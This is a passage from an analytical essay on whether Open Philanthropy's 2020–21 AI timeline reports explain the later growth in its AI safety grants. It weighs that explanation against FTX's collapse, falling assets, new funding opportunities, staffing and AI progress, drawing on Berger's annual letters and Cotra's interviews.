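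Total giving then doubled, to over $400 million. Karnofsky and Berger report in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that support for GiveWell's recommended charities rose from $100 million to $300 million. That accounts for nearly all the growth, and roughly $100 million went to everything else in each year. These figures are rounded, and AI's share of the remainder could have grown at the expense of other causes. Open Philanthropy did make major new AI grants in 2021, to Redwood Research and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Still, a rapid expansion of AI funding in response to the reports would be hard to fit into these totals.

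The plans for 2022 left more room for funding to grow. Karnofsky and Berger aimed to double total giving that year and triple it by 2025. They planned to hire more than 100 people over four years to scale up grantmaking, but did not explain why it should grow so fast. About $500 million of the 2022 money was provisionally for GiveWell's charities. Another $150 million was for a competition to support other foundations' programmes, though some of that may have fallen outside the year's total. That left between $150 million and $300 million for everything else, well above the previous year's amount.

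Open Philanthropy made these plans before ChatGPT's release and before FTX collapsed, so neither event can explain them. If the reports raised the AI budget, the increase most likely came in these plans. But the funder's assets had also been growing, and no one involved has attributed the plans to a forecast.

### The reasons given from 2022 onwards

Open Philanthropy grouped AI with biosecurity and some community-building under "longtermism", a portfolio it renamed "global catastrophic risks" in 2023. Its explanations usually cover the whole portfolio, not just AI.

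| Change | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in longtermist grants, 2022 | These areas could "productively absorb more spending than before" | Opportunities |
| Review of the split between portfolios, from late 2022 | Lower assets made "tradeoffs much more direct" | Assets and opportunities |
| End of a pause on new commitments, early 2023 | "Stronger marginal funding opportunities" after FTX's collapse | Opportunities |
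| Plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks, 2023 | Lower assets, FTX's collapse and the prominence of AI | Assets, opportunities and AI progress |
| Large hiring round, 2023 | Too few staff for the available opportunities | Opportunities |
| Expansion of technical AI safety, 2025 | Better AI had made experiments on safety "more tractable" | AI progress |
| Preparation for early arrival, 2025 | A faster response if timelines prove short | Timelines |

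The first two reasons in the table come from Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, and the next three from his *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024). He cited none of the timeline reports in explaining these decisions. Only the last row is about timelines, and it concerns the possibility of early arrival rather than anyone's published estimate of it.

The doubling plan matters most because it came out of a formal review of how to split funding between causes. Open Philanthropy had once called its worldview investigations "crucial" to that decision. The review began at the end of 2022 and ended in a recommendation to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Berger later explained the review's reasoning in enough detail for readers to assess how large an effect each factor might have had.

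### FTX and the value of another dollar

Before FTX collapsed in November 2022, it financed a charitable fund that supported many of the same groups as Open Philanthropy. Berger's colleagues had expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. The collapse cut their estimate of future money for reducing catastrophic risks by more than half.

Where they lacked better data, they assumed that returns to giving were logarithmic. If a field has F dollars and does k × ln(F) of good, where k is a constant, the next dollar does k/F of good, so halving F doubles the value of the next dollar. By this reasoning, FTX's collapse more than doubled the value of the next dollar given to AI safety, without any change in beliefs about AI.

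Cotra's revised forecast could have had a similar effect. Earlier in 2022, she had raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. If the value of AI work is proportional to that chance, her revision would have multiplied the value by about 2.3. Berger gave a calculation for FTX but none for the forecast. Either would have justified a large increase, so we can't tell from the size of the increase which one mattered.

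FTX had also affected Open Philanthropy's spending before it collapsed. Berger wrote that FTX's huge commitments had made resources seem more abundant and "lowered our own bar" when Open Philanthropy helped to buy Wytham Abbey, a conference venue in Oxford. A lower standard could explain some of the growth in grants before the collapse. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants on catastrophic risks and kept it there, so it planned to double its spending only if it could find enough good grants.

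### Money, progress and applicants

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's owner, lost value. The assets had recovered about half the loss by March 2024. Berger argued that many global health grants only just met the standard for funding, whereas catastrophic-risk grants varied more and some were far above it. When money is short, the standard rises, which rules out many health grants but few AI grants. AI's share of funding could therefore grow because Good Ventures had less money.

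Open Philanthropy's founders, Tuna and Moskovitz, want to give away nearly all their money within their lifetimes. This plan pushed spending up in the longer run, because it requires giving large amounts every year whatever anyone believes about AI.

Berger wrote in his 2024 review that AI advances over the previous two years had led him to expect "more transformative outcomes" and to consider the cause more important. He said some colleagues had been less surprised because they already thought such breakthroughs likely. That expectation may have come from Cotra's work, or from the conversations that preceded it. New laws, international summits and government AI safety institutes had also made policy grants more promising, and would have done so whether transformative AI was ten years away or forty.

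Berger was still revising his views two years later. In his 2026 letter he admitted that he had at first doubted his colleagues' claims about the importance of AI risk, and that people with short timelines had predicted progress much better than he had. He had half expected AI to slow down each year, but it hadn't. He cited new models and measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. As co-chief executive he must have known about the 2020 reports, but by his own account AI's progress was what persuaded him.

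The reason he gave most often was that there were more good projects. He estimated that fundable opportunities in catastrophic risks had increased by around 50% a year "over the past few years". Three years at that rate would multiply them by about 3.4. Open Philanthropy's grants in this portfolio grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, so the increase in opportunities could explain much of the growth but probably not all of it. The rest might have come from a lower standard for funding, larger grants or greater urgency.

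This explanation is partly linked to timelines, because Open Philanthropy had helped to create the opportunities. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The first full cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Many of its graduates work at organisations that need funding. If Karnofsky's 2016 judgement raised the priority of building the field, it also indirectly increased the number of applicants years later. The reports came too late to have contributed much to that increase.

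Berger also wrote that a shortage of projects to fund had been the main limit on longtermist spending before 2022. A forecast that made AI more urgent could not have raised spending much during that time unless it led the funder to hire people to find or create more projects. But the number of programme staff in the portfolio only doubled from 2019 to 2022, which Berger thought was too slow.

Yudkowsky charged that the reports made Open Philanthropy too relaxed. If he was right, one would expect slow hiring. But in his review of 2024, Berger blamed the "too slow" pace of technical grants on the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointing results from earlier grants. He also thought he and his colleagues had been slow to notice that better AI systems were making the research more productive. A belief that AI was 30 years away could have contributed to all of this, but he did not say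 that it had.

### From forecasting to grants

Cotra's career is the clearest link between the timeline research and later grants. She joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 and made no grants for more than six years. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said it had always seemed a little strange to her to be writing long reports at an organisation whose main business was giving away money. She started making grants after FTX collapsed and hundreds of people lost grants they were counting on. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency support, and she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks.

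She took over the technical safety programme in late 2023. Everyone who had worked on it had left, some for FTX's fund. She said most technical grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 seemed to have depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. The programme had no detailed account of how each line of research would reduce the danger.

This is strong evidence that her report did not decide individual technical grants. She knew the report better than anyone and had nothing to gain by playing down its influence. But she had not been making those grants herself, and a rule of thumb for choosing researchers doesn't determine how much money the programme gets.

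Under Cotra, the programme began to fund research on questions close to those she had studied as a forecaster. Her main initiative was a call for benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. She wanted early warning of whether agents were becoming effective, which is partly a question about timelines. The call led to $25 million in grants, and a companion call for other evidence about AI's effects added $2–3 million. Her forecasting experience therefore shaped about half of a year's technical spending, although she was seeking new evidence rather than applying the forecast she had published in 2020.

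It may also have slowed spending. Cotra wanted to understand the case for each research direction in depth, and she conceded that a critic could say she might have funded twice as much with less effort. Her successor, Peter Favaloro, issued a broader call for proposals in early 2025, for at least $40 million over a few months. Open Philanthropy had also issued a call in 2021, for alignment projects that worked with deep learning. That call had led to grants by the end of 2022, but Berger's review of 2022 didn't give their total.

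Cotra also said the organisation had done so much forecasting because Karnofsky wanted it. She thought different leaders would probably have paid an outside institute to do the work. Karnofsky went on leave in March 2023 and did not return to running the organisation. Cotra said the remaining leaders had less background in AI and less interest in such research. So the reports' most important reader had stopped running the organisation before most of the growth in technical grants.

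Before that, Cotra had also worked on how to compare the returns to different catastrophic-risk causes and how to divide a budget between worldviews, according to Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra*. A timeline estimate could easily have affected the budget through this work, but Open Philanthropy has not published a cause-by-cause budget that used one.

### What the funder credits now

In retrospect, Open Philanthropy's leaders credit Karnofsky's 2016 estimate. Berger quoted it in his review of 2024 and called it, together with the early grants, "very prescient in hindsight". Berger and Oehlsen gave the same history in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* in 2025, without mentioning the reports of 2020 and 2021 in it.

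The absence of the technical reports from both pieces is weaker evidence than it looks. Quoting the 10% chance by 2036 makes the funder look good, because that estimate seemed bold in 2016 and cautious by 2025. Cotra's median of 2050 looks worse in hindsight, and an organisation asking other donors to trust its judgement has little reason to mention it. Both pieces were also short and written for a general audience, and one early number is easier to explain than a set of technical reports.

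Timelines became an explicit budget question in 2025. In March, Berger wrote that they had "seemingly shortened", and that a central question was whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. One major consideration was whether there were enough good projects to fund. That year Open Philanthropy also began preparing to act more quickly if transformative AI comes soon, and Claire Zabel now leads that work. It simplified grant approval for the technical call, and technical spending more than tripled.

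Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson all left the organisation in 2025. In his letter the following March, Berger said that he had benefited greatly from their work. But he also felt a growing need for researchers who could turn big-picture ideas into a grantmaking strategy, because the gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan was large. He described rebuilding an AI research team "to more effectively inform our grantmaking" as a possible priority for 2026. This suggests he thought research and grants could have been more closely connected, though he was writing about AI strategy in general and not about timelines.

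He did not promise another large rise in AI grants in 2026. Some teams would spend their time creating new organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028, which he preferred to faster short-term growth. A funder certain that transformative AI was a year away would probably choose differently, so Coefficient Giving still seems to be planning for a range of dates.

Funding for other causes has grown at the same time. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more philanthropic money in future. Berger expected some of that money to come from the AI boom. Rapid progress in AI can therefore increase AI grants both by making the cause seem more urgent and by making donors richer.

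The line between AI funding and other funding is also becoming less clear. In June 2026, Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a Coefficient Giving programme worth $10–30 million on global health and wellbeing "in an era of transformative AI". A count of AI safety grants would miss this money, though the funder would probably not run the programme if it thought transformative AI was a century away.

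### The limits of timing

Cotra's revised forecast, the fall in assets, FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release all came in 2022, and Open Philanthropy began reviewing how it split its funding between causes at the end of that year. Any of these could have contributed to the decision to double spending on catastrophic risks, and annual totals cannot separate their effects. The tripling of technical grants in 2025 is easier to interpret, because it came more than four years after the reports and Berger gave a specific reason for it.

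Biosecurity is a useful comparison because it shared a portfolio with AI, depended on the same donors, and had also attracted money from FTX. Changes in the donors' wealth or in FTX's fortunes should have affected both causes, while a timeline report should have affected AI much more than biosecurity. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would also have raised AI funding relative to biosecurity, so the comparison works best before then.

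The question could therefore be settled by comparing the AI and biosecurity budgets planned in the summer of 2020, before Cotra's colleagues had finished reviewing her draft, with the versions from 2021. If planned AI spending for 2022 rose between the two while planned biosecurity spending stayed the same, neither FTX's collapse nor ChatGPT could be the reason. GPT-3 could be, since it also came out in the summer of 2020, so a note beside the new figure would still have to connect it to Cotra's forecast. For the later decision, the main thing to check is whether the recommendation that Tuna and Moskovitz received in 2023 includes calculations of the split between causes for more than one probability of transformative AI by 2036.
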